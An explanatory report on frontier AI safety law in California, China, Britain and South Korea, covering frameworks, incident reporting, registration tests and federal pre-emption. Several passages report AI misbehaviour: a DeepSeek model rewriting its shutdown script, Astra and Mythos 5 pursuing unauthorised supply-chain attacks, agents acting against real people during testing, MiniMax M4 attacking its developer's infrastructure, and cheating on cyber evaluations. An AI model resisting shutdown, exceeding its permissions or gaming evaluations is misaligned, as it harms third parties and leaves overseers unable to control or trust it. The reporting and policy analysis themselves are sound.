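Outsiders cannot easily tell how well this has worked, because incident reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to begin publishing anonymised summaries until January 2027. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues therefore concentrate on decisions the state has yet to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They call the law a "critical first step", but think California still needs stronger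 capacity for testing models and fuller information about serious incidents. Some of the writers have since moved to the Office of Emergency Services and to Anthropic, so they know the law from inside government and industry but also have a stake in it.

The incidents of 2026 show why the information may be incomplete. Under SB 53, theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face may therefore have fallen outside the reporting duty. The EU's Code, by contrast, covers the theft of weights even if nobody is hurt.

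So far California has relied on what companies report more than it has checked their claims. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries that the companies write, and SB 53 gives it no power to test models, whereas the EU's AI Office has that power. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

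### What California proposed in November 2026

Newsom returned to some of the ideas he had vetoed. On 18 September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue models, he ordered state agencies to draft new safety plans and consider a "kill switch" (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The California Governor's Office published the resulting recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement covers both existing laws and new proposals, but only SB 53 currently places safety duties on frontier developers.

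| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Must publish and follow a framework of their own |
| SB 813 | Signed, with criteria for approving verifiers due by 1 May 2027 | May choose to have a state-approved body assess their models |
| AB 1405 | Signed, with a register of AI auditors from 2029 | None directly, since it regulates the auditors |
| September executive order | In force | None directly, since it instructs state agencies |
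| November recommendations | Proposals only | Would have to meet state safety standards and accept outside testing |

Under SB 813, a company sued over harm from its AI can cite an assessment in its defence. Moses notes that the assessment is relevant to liability but does not settle it.

The November proposals would change who sets the targets. The state would write baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and use. Companies would need a verified way to contain or shut down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement. Lawmakers would still have to decide how much risk the baseline standards allow, which the announcement does not specify.

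Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Lawmakers have already proposed stationing independent auditors at the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Another bill, AB 1, was introduced on 7 December. Mowshowitz endorsed it in *RTFB* (2026) because it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been". SB 27, introduced the same day, would limit the pace of development. California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so rules adopted in 2027 would normally begin in 2028, though lawmakers can bring that forward with a two-thirds vote.

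### The federal attempts to override state law

In 2025, Republicans in Congress added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to a budget bill. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 that July. A later attempt to put a ban in the annual defence bill also failed.

In December 2025 President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing an executive order against state AI laws. The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal broadband funds. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress has to pass a statute that overrides the state law, which lawyers call pre-emption, or a court has to find that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month despite the order. California's laws are among the targets of the Justice Department's task force, Moses reports.

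Supporters of a single national rule argue that a frontier model is a national product. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog contrasts AI rules with California's standards for pig pens. A farmer can build separate pens for meat sold in California, but a developer cannot afford a separate training run for each state. If a California rule changes how a company trains its model, users in Texas get the changed model too, although they had no vote on the rule. FREOPP's *AI regulation is coming to your state* counts 1,561 AI bills in 45 states by March 2026 and warns that they will slow American developers while China advances.

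That count covers every kind of AI bill, and few of them concern catastrophic risk. The three frontier laws share most of their definitions, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the states may have coordinated them. The laws regulate documents and reports more than how models are trained. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and pays for the Illinois audit should have little trouble complying in the other two states.

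Defenders of the state laws reply that there is no national rule for them to conflict with. Pritzker said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The federal government turned to voluntary testing in 2026, so the state laws are the only American statutes that require a frontier developer to have a safety framework. They may also be useful trials for a national law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

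The states have the stronger case on current laws, because those laws conflict only in minor ways and overriding them would leave a gap in regulation. The case for one national rule will become stronger if California adopts its November proposals. Two states could then set different training standards or disagree about whether a model must be shut down, and developers could not resolve those conflicts by following the stricter deadline.

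A federal law could set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's plan or treat it as a floor. Only a ceiling would fully prevent conflicting duties, but a weak one would also override stronger state protections. SB 53 offers a partial compromise by letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reports instead of the state's. The law also uses pre-emption within California, barring cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

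By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws, and SB 53 remained in force. New York's law and the Illinois registration duty take effect on 1 January 2027, days before a new Congress takes up its own AI bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. There is much less agreement on whether a government should decide what those frameworks must contain.

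## From 2023: China sets safety standards alongside its push for domestic models

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a government check before offering a mass-market chatbot to the Chinese public. California and New York instead let developers write their own safety rules and then hold them to those rules. China's check mostly covers the content a model produces. For weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, China still relies mainly on non-binding guidance and developers' own promises.

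### Registration before release

Seven Chinese central government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Measures apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China.

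A provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The draft would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for an assessment before offering a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording still covers almost any popular chatbot, since millions of people could discuss politics with it.

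A provider applies through the CAC's provincial office and submits its own safety assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Officials test the model before the national office decides. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

Regulators can ask a provider to explain its training data and algorithms. They can punish violations under existing laws on cybersecurity and data. If those laws don't cover a violation, they can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also block foreign services that break the rules.

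The Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A Chinese developer can therefore train a very large model and use it internally without registering, whereas California requires reports on catastrophic risk from internal use. The Measures also seem not to cover publishing model weights for download, as long as the developer provides no service with them. A company that builds a public chatbot on those weights must register.

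### What counts as a pass

The main national standard for registration is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, and twelve are commercial offences or violations of personal rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and MiniMax were among the companies that helped draft the standard.

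| What the developer tests | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people and separately by software | 1,000 questions for each check | At least 90% acceptable |
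| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A developer must also reject any source of training data, such as a website, if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy".

Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

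Suppose a developer uses the smallest samples allowed. Human reviewers accept 921 of the 1,000 answers and the software accepts 908, so the model passes both content checks. It also passes the refusal check by refusing 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse (97 percent). But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer (6 percent), and the limit is 15. The standard requires every result to be satisfactory, so the model fails. To pass, it must answer at least three more of those questions while still refusing at least 285 of the others.

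Because the pass rates are averages, a model can pass despite a serious weakness. A bank of 2,000 content questions needs only 50 on the promotion of terrorism, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25. A model could get all 25 wrong and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test might also miss the problem. If 20 of the 500 questions in its bank were about terrorism, a sample of 300 would include about 12, and a model that answered those 12 instead of refusing could still score 96 percent.

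None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though the entries on terrorism and illegal content might cover some dangerous answers. The standard also measures how a model usually responds, whereas a capability threshold concerns the most help a determined user could get from the model.

The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, so missing a pass rate is not in itself an offence. But the standard supports registration, and a provider that falls short has little reason to expect approval. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

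Recent enforcement has also concerned content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026 because of new sector rules and the duty to label AI-generated material. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) reports that the CAC punished apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI over labels.

### Guidance that can turn into rules

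A different document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, covers the dangers that Western frameworks concentrate on. TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, published the first version in September 2024 and the second a year later. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain that the framework is not binding, but that many of China's leading experts on AI policy and testing contributed to it.

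The second version warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. To guard against loss of control, it calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggests "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. It also warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but recommends only that developers assess more carefully how flaws spread from a base model to the products built on it.

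The second version also introduced risk grades, which depend on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. An agent that controls part of a power grid would presumably get a higher grade than an equally capable model that writes advertisements for one shop, whereas a compute threshold would treat the two the same. The framework leaves regulators in each sector to adapt the grades, and until they do, developers cannot tell which safeguards a grade requires.

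Such guidance can quickly lead to formal standards. TC260 had a draft plan for technical standards four months after the first version, and some of the planned standards, those on labelling, were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on risk grading. Mills reports that the CAC published a third version in September 2026, which extends to AI agents and open-source models.

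The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding but places few requirements on model developers. Its new article on AI commits the state to support research, build up computing power and training data, improve ethical rules and strengthen risk monitoring, but it doesn't set thresholds or require tests for developers. The law's higher fines are more likely to affect them, because the 2023 Measures rely on it for some of their penalties. The maximum fine for the gravest breaches is now 10 million yuan, roughly $1.4 million.

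Courts may add a different kind of pressure. The Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion under which a provider of AI software is liable for harm only if the provider was at fault. Yablonskaya (2026) notes in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that, according to the official commentary, developers and providers should take more care as their systems become more autonomous. A company that ignored known signs of loss of control could find it hard to argue that it was not at fault.

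| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it means for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Binding | Assessment and registration for public services that could influence opinion |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but used for registration | Pass rates for training data and answers |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding | Higher fines, with no safety threshold for models |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Guidance | No duty until regulators turn it into standards or rules |
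| Export controls on AI technology | Proposed in October 2026 | State oversight of transfers abroad |

In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led test for large models that covers problems such as data leaks and false answers. Chinese officials announced a much broader plan in November. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) reports that they are preparing safety standards for AI from development to use, as well as legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. The standards would partly address the risk of AI escaping human control. If they bind developers during training, they will close the gap that the 2023 Measures left for models not yet offered to the public. Officials have given no date.

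### What Chinese developers have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments arranged by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study frontier risks. Like the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, these don't specify any result that would stop a release.

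The closest Chinese counterpart to the Western frameworks came from outside the big model companies. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets two thresholds for each danger, a yellow line that gives early warning and a red line that marks unacceptable risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and the developer can release it with routine monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend release, development or both.

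The laboratory published test results for recent Chinese and foreign models in the same month, and none had crossed a red line.

| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, uncontrolled AI research | All models in the green zone |
| Self-replication, strategic deception | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most in yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Testers could not rule out yellow for most models |

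The last row describes the same uncertainty that led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 safeguards two months earlier. The Shanghai laboratory could not make other companies respond to a yellow result, however, and its finding on cyberattacks is now out of date. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times on 8 December, reported that MiniMax's new model, M4, had found unknown flaws in widely used software, broken published encryption schemes and attacked the company's own infrastructure during testing and training. MiniMax held back some of M4's abilities from the public version and plans to offer them to a limited group of approved research institutions in China.

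DeepSeek had published a 12-page summary of its risk policy five days earlier. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company considers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights, because its filters run on its own servers and are not included in a download. Before publishing any weights, the company tests the model without those filters.

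The tests place the model in one of three tiers for each danger:

- L1 is for a model weaker than the best one already available for download. DeepSeek can publish the weights under its standard procedures.
- L2 is for a model that matches or beats the best downloadable one but not the leading closed models. DeepSeek must compare the risk with its red lines, add safeguards, consider a gradual release and get approval from its ethics committee.
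- L3 is for a model that matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if its analysis shows a margin of safety below the red lines.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). These options do not commit DeepSeek to stopping training.

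The tiers depend on what rivals have released, which gives competitors more influence than they have under OpenAI's competitor clause. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 50 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 60, which puts it in L2. If another company then releases a downloadable model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, though it is as dangerous as before. DeepSeek could reasonably reply that attackers would simply download the stronger model. But if several developers follow the same rule, each stronger release raises the score that the next model can reach without approval. The Frontier Model Forum warned about this "risk creep". Red lines could stop it, but a model in L1 does not need a red-line analysis.

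刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal affairs and product, with outside experts invited when necessary. DeepSeek requires the teams that test models to be independent of those that manage releases. However, it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and does not promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 release, so outsiders would have to trust the company's assessment of its most dangerous models.

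They have some reason to want more. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them. The 40 percent figure applies to anyone who downloads the weights.

Among China's leading commercial developers, only DeepSeek appears to have published a document comparable to the Western frameworks. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reportedly announced new restrictions on misuse, but the public cannot learn from a list of restrictions what would make a company hold back a model. Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which both signed the Seoul commitments, were still missing from METR's list of frameworks. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, so Chinese developers have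 been slow to adopt a practice already common abroad.

### Growth, chips and open weights

China's safety rules were part of its industrial policy from the start. The 2023 Measures place "equal emphasis on development and security" and encourage Chinese innovation in algorithms and chips. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI Plus programme to spread AI through the economy, public services and research. Its target is for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. No Chinese safety document sets a comparable numerical target, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents.

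Chinese rules link AI safety with chips partly because the word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a rule about *anquan* can cover both harmful answers and dependence on foreign suppliers. The Measures encourage the use of "safe and reliable" chips and software. An earlier version of the registration standard, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, included a supply-chain security assessment of the hardware and software behind a model. The concern about suppliers is understandable, since American export controls have restricted China's access to the best chips since 2022, but using domestic chips does not prevent a model from helping an attacker.

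Huawei combined the aims of safety and domestic development in September 2025, when it trained a version of DeepSeek's R1 model on its own Ascend chips. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that "safe" meant avoiding harmful speech, incitement to illegal acts and politically sensitive content.

Open weights are the hardest part of balancing safety with support for domestic models. They have won Chinese developers users around the world, and Meinhardt and Nong (2025) judge in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support played a substantial role but is not guaranteed to continue. Once a developer publishes weights, neither it nor the CAC can withdraw them. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and AI that remains secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*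 that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the controls would apply when a company transfers a model's technology abroad, but not when foreigners use the model online. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that the proposal signals Beijing's ability to cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. The controls could become a safety check on open weights, the one kind of release that the 2023 Measures seem not to cover, but for now they look more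 like a way to retain valuable technology.

### How strict are the controls?

Many observers think China puts growth and political control ahead of safety. Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and that control of political content had driven its binding AI rules. The registration standard supports this view, since it requires at least 50 test questions on harm to the national image and related offences but none specifically on biological weapons.

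The opposite reading, based on officials' powers, is that a Chinese company faces a firmer barrier to launching a public chatbot than an American one does. The CAC can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market until its provider has registered it, and can later have the service suspended. No American authority has a general power to approve models before release, and even the EU's AI Office does not approve each one in advance.

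This second reading is right about the state's power but barely covers protection from catastrophe. Neither China's system nor California's would reliably stop a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. In China, the model might pass registration because few of the test questions would reveal the danger, and the company could publish the weights under its own rules. In California, a large developer would at least have to assess the danger and publish a summary, though nobody could forbid the release.

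China could require tests for dangerous capabilities sooner than the United States could. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) already reviews applications to register public AI services, has testers and can refuse registration, so it could add the tests by revising a standard. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) found that Chinese policy shifts between control and growth depending on how leaders see the country's technological position and economy. If that pattern holds, the government may be more likely to tighten the tests when it thinks China has caught up than when it fears falling behind.

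## From 2023: Britain, South Korea, Japan and India

Britain, South Korea, Japan and India want their own AI industries, but people and businesses there rely largely on frontier models built in the United States and China. Their governments have little direct control over how foreign developers train those models, and some ministers fear that strict rules would keep the best models out. Of the four, only South Korea has legal safety duties for the most capable models, and it is delaying most fines until at least 2027.

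| | Britain | South Korea | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | Nothing in law, since developers agree to tests | 10²⁶ operations of training compute, or use in a sensitive field | No specific trigger, only a general duty to cooperate with the government | Harm or illegal content covered by existing laws |
| Safety target for frontier models | None in law | Identify, assess and reduce risks, with no stated maximum | Voluntary guidelines | Voluntary guidelines |
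| Who judges | The AI Security Institute tests models but cannot make rulings | The Ministry of Science and ICT | The Cabinet's AI headquarters, which can investigate and advise | Existing regulators |
| Support for domestic models | Public computers and a sovereign AI fund | A state competition between national teams | Subsidised computing power | Subsidised chips for selected developers |

### What Britain's institute tests

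Britain set up its AI Security Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and gave it that name in February 2025. By December of that year, the institute had tested more than 30 models. Its staff examine whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or help with chemical and biological weapons, how easily an attacker can get past its safeguards, and whether it acts against its users' wishes.

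In one kind of cyber test, an AI agent has to complete a multi-step attack on a simulated network. The AI Security Institute reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of these attacks from start to end. The score depends partly on how much compute the testers allow, because agents with more compute can solve harder tasks. In July, the institute found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A score may therefore understate an agent's ability if the testers allowed too little compute, or overstate it if the agent cheated.

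The institute's findings are sometimes less reassuring than the developer's. OpenAI reported that Astra never tried to break into the surrounding security systems in its simulated tests. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after Astra's release, the institute published results from a different simulation, in which Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software or a supplier that the real target depends on. Both results can be right because the tests differ, but a government without its own testers would have had only OpenAI's.

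Testing also carries risks. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at the institute took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened its security and later studied why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. On 1 October it acknowledged that some of the security work was unfinished.

The institute also tests models that anyone can download. In cyber tests, the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If Britain persuaded only the developers of closed models to restrict a new hacking ability, attackers might still get it from a downloadable model within a year.

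### Access by agreement

The institute cannot compel a company to share a model. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that it relies on developers' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this. Developers benefit from sharing, since the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in their models before release. But the institute cannot delay a release or make a company fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

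In September 2026, the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The restriction lasted 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report on 12 October that developers could again share models early without upsetting the Trump administration. The same day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that British officials had spent weeks working with the developers and the American government to keep the institute's access, and confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini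 4 Argon.

The arrangement was still working in early December. In *USA: Anthropic* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), an answer to a member of Parliament, the Foreign Office said that the institute continued to test the most capable models before their release. But officials could not enforce the arrangement and had needed weeks of diplomacy to keep it.

### Best practice without a mandate

Also on 12 October, the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The paper argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the methods developers use to manage risk, and that dangers now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. A test shortly before release can come too late. The institute therefore wants to work with developers on the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent.

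It is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", though the practices could later inform formal standards. Starting with voluntary guidance makes sense because the institute depends on developers for access, and their engineers know things about training and containment that officials don't. Voluntary guidance can also become binding, as it has in China. But a developer can adopt the cheap practices and skip the expensive ones, and the institute's only remedy would be to complain.

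According to Reed and Elmore, the institute will publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the group's presidency. Other governments could write the same standards into law, even if Britain leaves them voluntary.

### The committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Parliament to go further. Its report *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, finds ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Rules in other countries already address most of these gaps, at least in part.

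| What the committee found missing or inadequate in Britain | Nearest equivalent elsewhere |
|---|---|
| A definition of acceptable harm and risk | California defines catastrophic harm, but sets no maximum probability |
| Powers to get access to models | The EU's AI Office can demand access |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | California requires reports on risks from internal use |
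| Evidence of safety before release | The EU's Code requires a report by release day, with some extensions |
| Mandatory incident reports | The EU and California both require them |
| Powers to restrict or halt a model | The European Commission can restrict or recall one |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights | China has proposed export controls, mainly over technology transfer |
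| Liability and redress | China's highest court asks whether an AI provider was at fault |
| Protection for whistleblowers | California and Illinois protect some safety staff |

The missing definition of acceptable risk is the hardest gap to fill by copying others. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament, that the government has interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms, whether accidental or deliberate. That interpretation covers nearly every harm but doesn't specify how much is too much. The committee thinks a government that answers to Parliament must set that limit. Currently, a developer can follow its own assessment when it differs from the institute's.

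The committee also recommends combining several approaches, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights and an international convention. The duty might work like Britain's workplace safety law, which requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Parliament would not have to choose a compute threshold or predict every danger. But courts would need some idea of what a reasonable AI developer does, and they could look to the institute's best practice for that.

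The committee presents these rules as good for growth. Britain gains from AI only if businesses and the public use it, and the committee argues that they will not use AI they don't trust. It also admits that most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

### The government's response so far

Ministers usually have two months to answer a committee report, so the formal reply is due in January 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave an early answer on 30 November, when he told senior members of Parliament that Britain would pursue four principles:

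- People must stay in control of AI, be able to tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risk, perhaps from inside the companies.
- AI must serve good purposes, with powerful models in the hands of people who will not misuse them.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) and thought the principles echoed much of the committee's report. The principles do support incident reports and independent checks, but they don't define acceptable risk. Burnham offered them as the start of an international conversation and didn't announce a British law to enforce them. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) likewise calls on nations to act together.

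Burnham had a letter from the AI Security Institute to support his case. The institute believed, with much uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027.

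Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds was more direct, telling the BBC that a national law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Labour had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto, and as recently as September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

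Reynolds's fear is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mixed. Developers still sell their models in the European Union, which has a binding law, although its market is much larger than Britain's. No British law prompted the institute's loss of access in September. Much would depend on the law's contents, since a power to halt training might give a developer reason to leave, but a duty to report incidents would give it little.

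A narrower change may come sooner. Narayan said in October that ministers were considering amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as health, energy and drinking water. The amendments might, for example, require reports of near misses involving AI. Such a rule would be easier to enforce because the operators of those services are in Britain, but it would do little to change how a foreign developer trains a model.

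### Britain's own industry

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. To support more independent work, the British government has promised up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit and expanded the country's public computers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced chips. If each chip ran at the speed in the European Commission's worked example, the machine would need about 14 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, and the scientists who share it could not use it during that time.

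Britain may do better by selling assurance, which means testing AI systems and certifying them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the sector already supports 12,500 jobs and contributes more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The government thinks assurance could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. The institute's free testing software, Inspect, helps new firms enter the market, and safety institutes in other countries also use it.

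This gives Britain an unusual commercial interest in strict safety targets, since British firms could be hired to run the required tests. It also gives the government a reason to keep the institute on good terms with the companies it examines.

### South Korea's two categories

South Korea put AI duties into law before it had much experience testing frontier models. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has separate rules for "high-performance" and "high-impact" AI. It also has transparency rules for generative AI, such as a requirement that developers disclose realistic artificial content.

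| | High-performance AI | High-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a system into the category | At least 10²⁶ operations of cumulative training compute | Use in a field such as health care, energy, hiring or lending, where it could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights |
| Main duties | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents | Explain results, protect users, allow human intervention and keep records |
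| Articles of the act | 32 | 33 to 35 |

Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) adds that operators of high-impact AI must also "make efforts" to assess its effect on fundamental rights. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can belong to both categories. A hospital product built on a frontier model could therefore be subject to both sets of duties, while a small program that screens loan applications would be subject only to the high-impact duties.

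Like China's risk grades, the high-impact category depends partly on how people use a system, so it can cover a modest model that a power company relies on. It would not cover a model that falls just below the compute threshold but could help a criminal make a weapon, because making weapons isn't one of the regulated uses.

A decree under the act sets the compute threshold, which matches the American one and is ten times the European Union's. When the act took effect, the government said that no model offered in South Korea yet met its criteria for high-performance AI, so the strictest part of the law initially applied to nobody.

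Neither the act nor the decree sets a maximum level of risk. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT issues package of regulations* describes the ministry notices and guidelines that fill in the details. The notices specify what a company must document and when it must file, and the guidelines provide checklists, examples and forms. The ministry's guidelines are not binding, but a company that follows them can expect fewer disputes with the ministry.

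### A law with a grace period

The Ministry of Science and ICT refused to suspend the duties themselves. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry kept the decree largely as drafted after companies and others commented, but promised to enforce it flexibly. The ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year. The US International Trade Administration lists exceptions for serious harm to society, such as deaths or human rights violations.

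IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the government has neutralised its own law by delaying the consequences and narrowing the scope. It cites the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also added "Strategy" to the name of the National AI Committee, which oversees the law, and the article takes this as a sign that growth now matters more than supervision.

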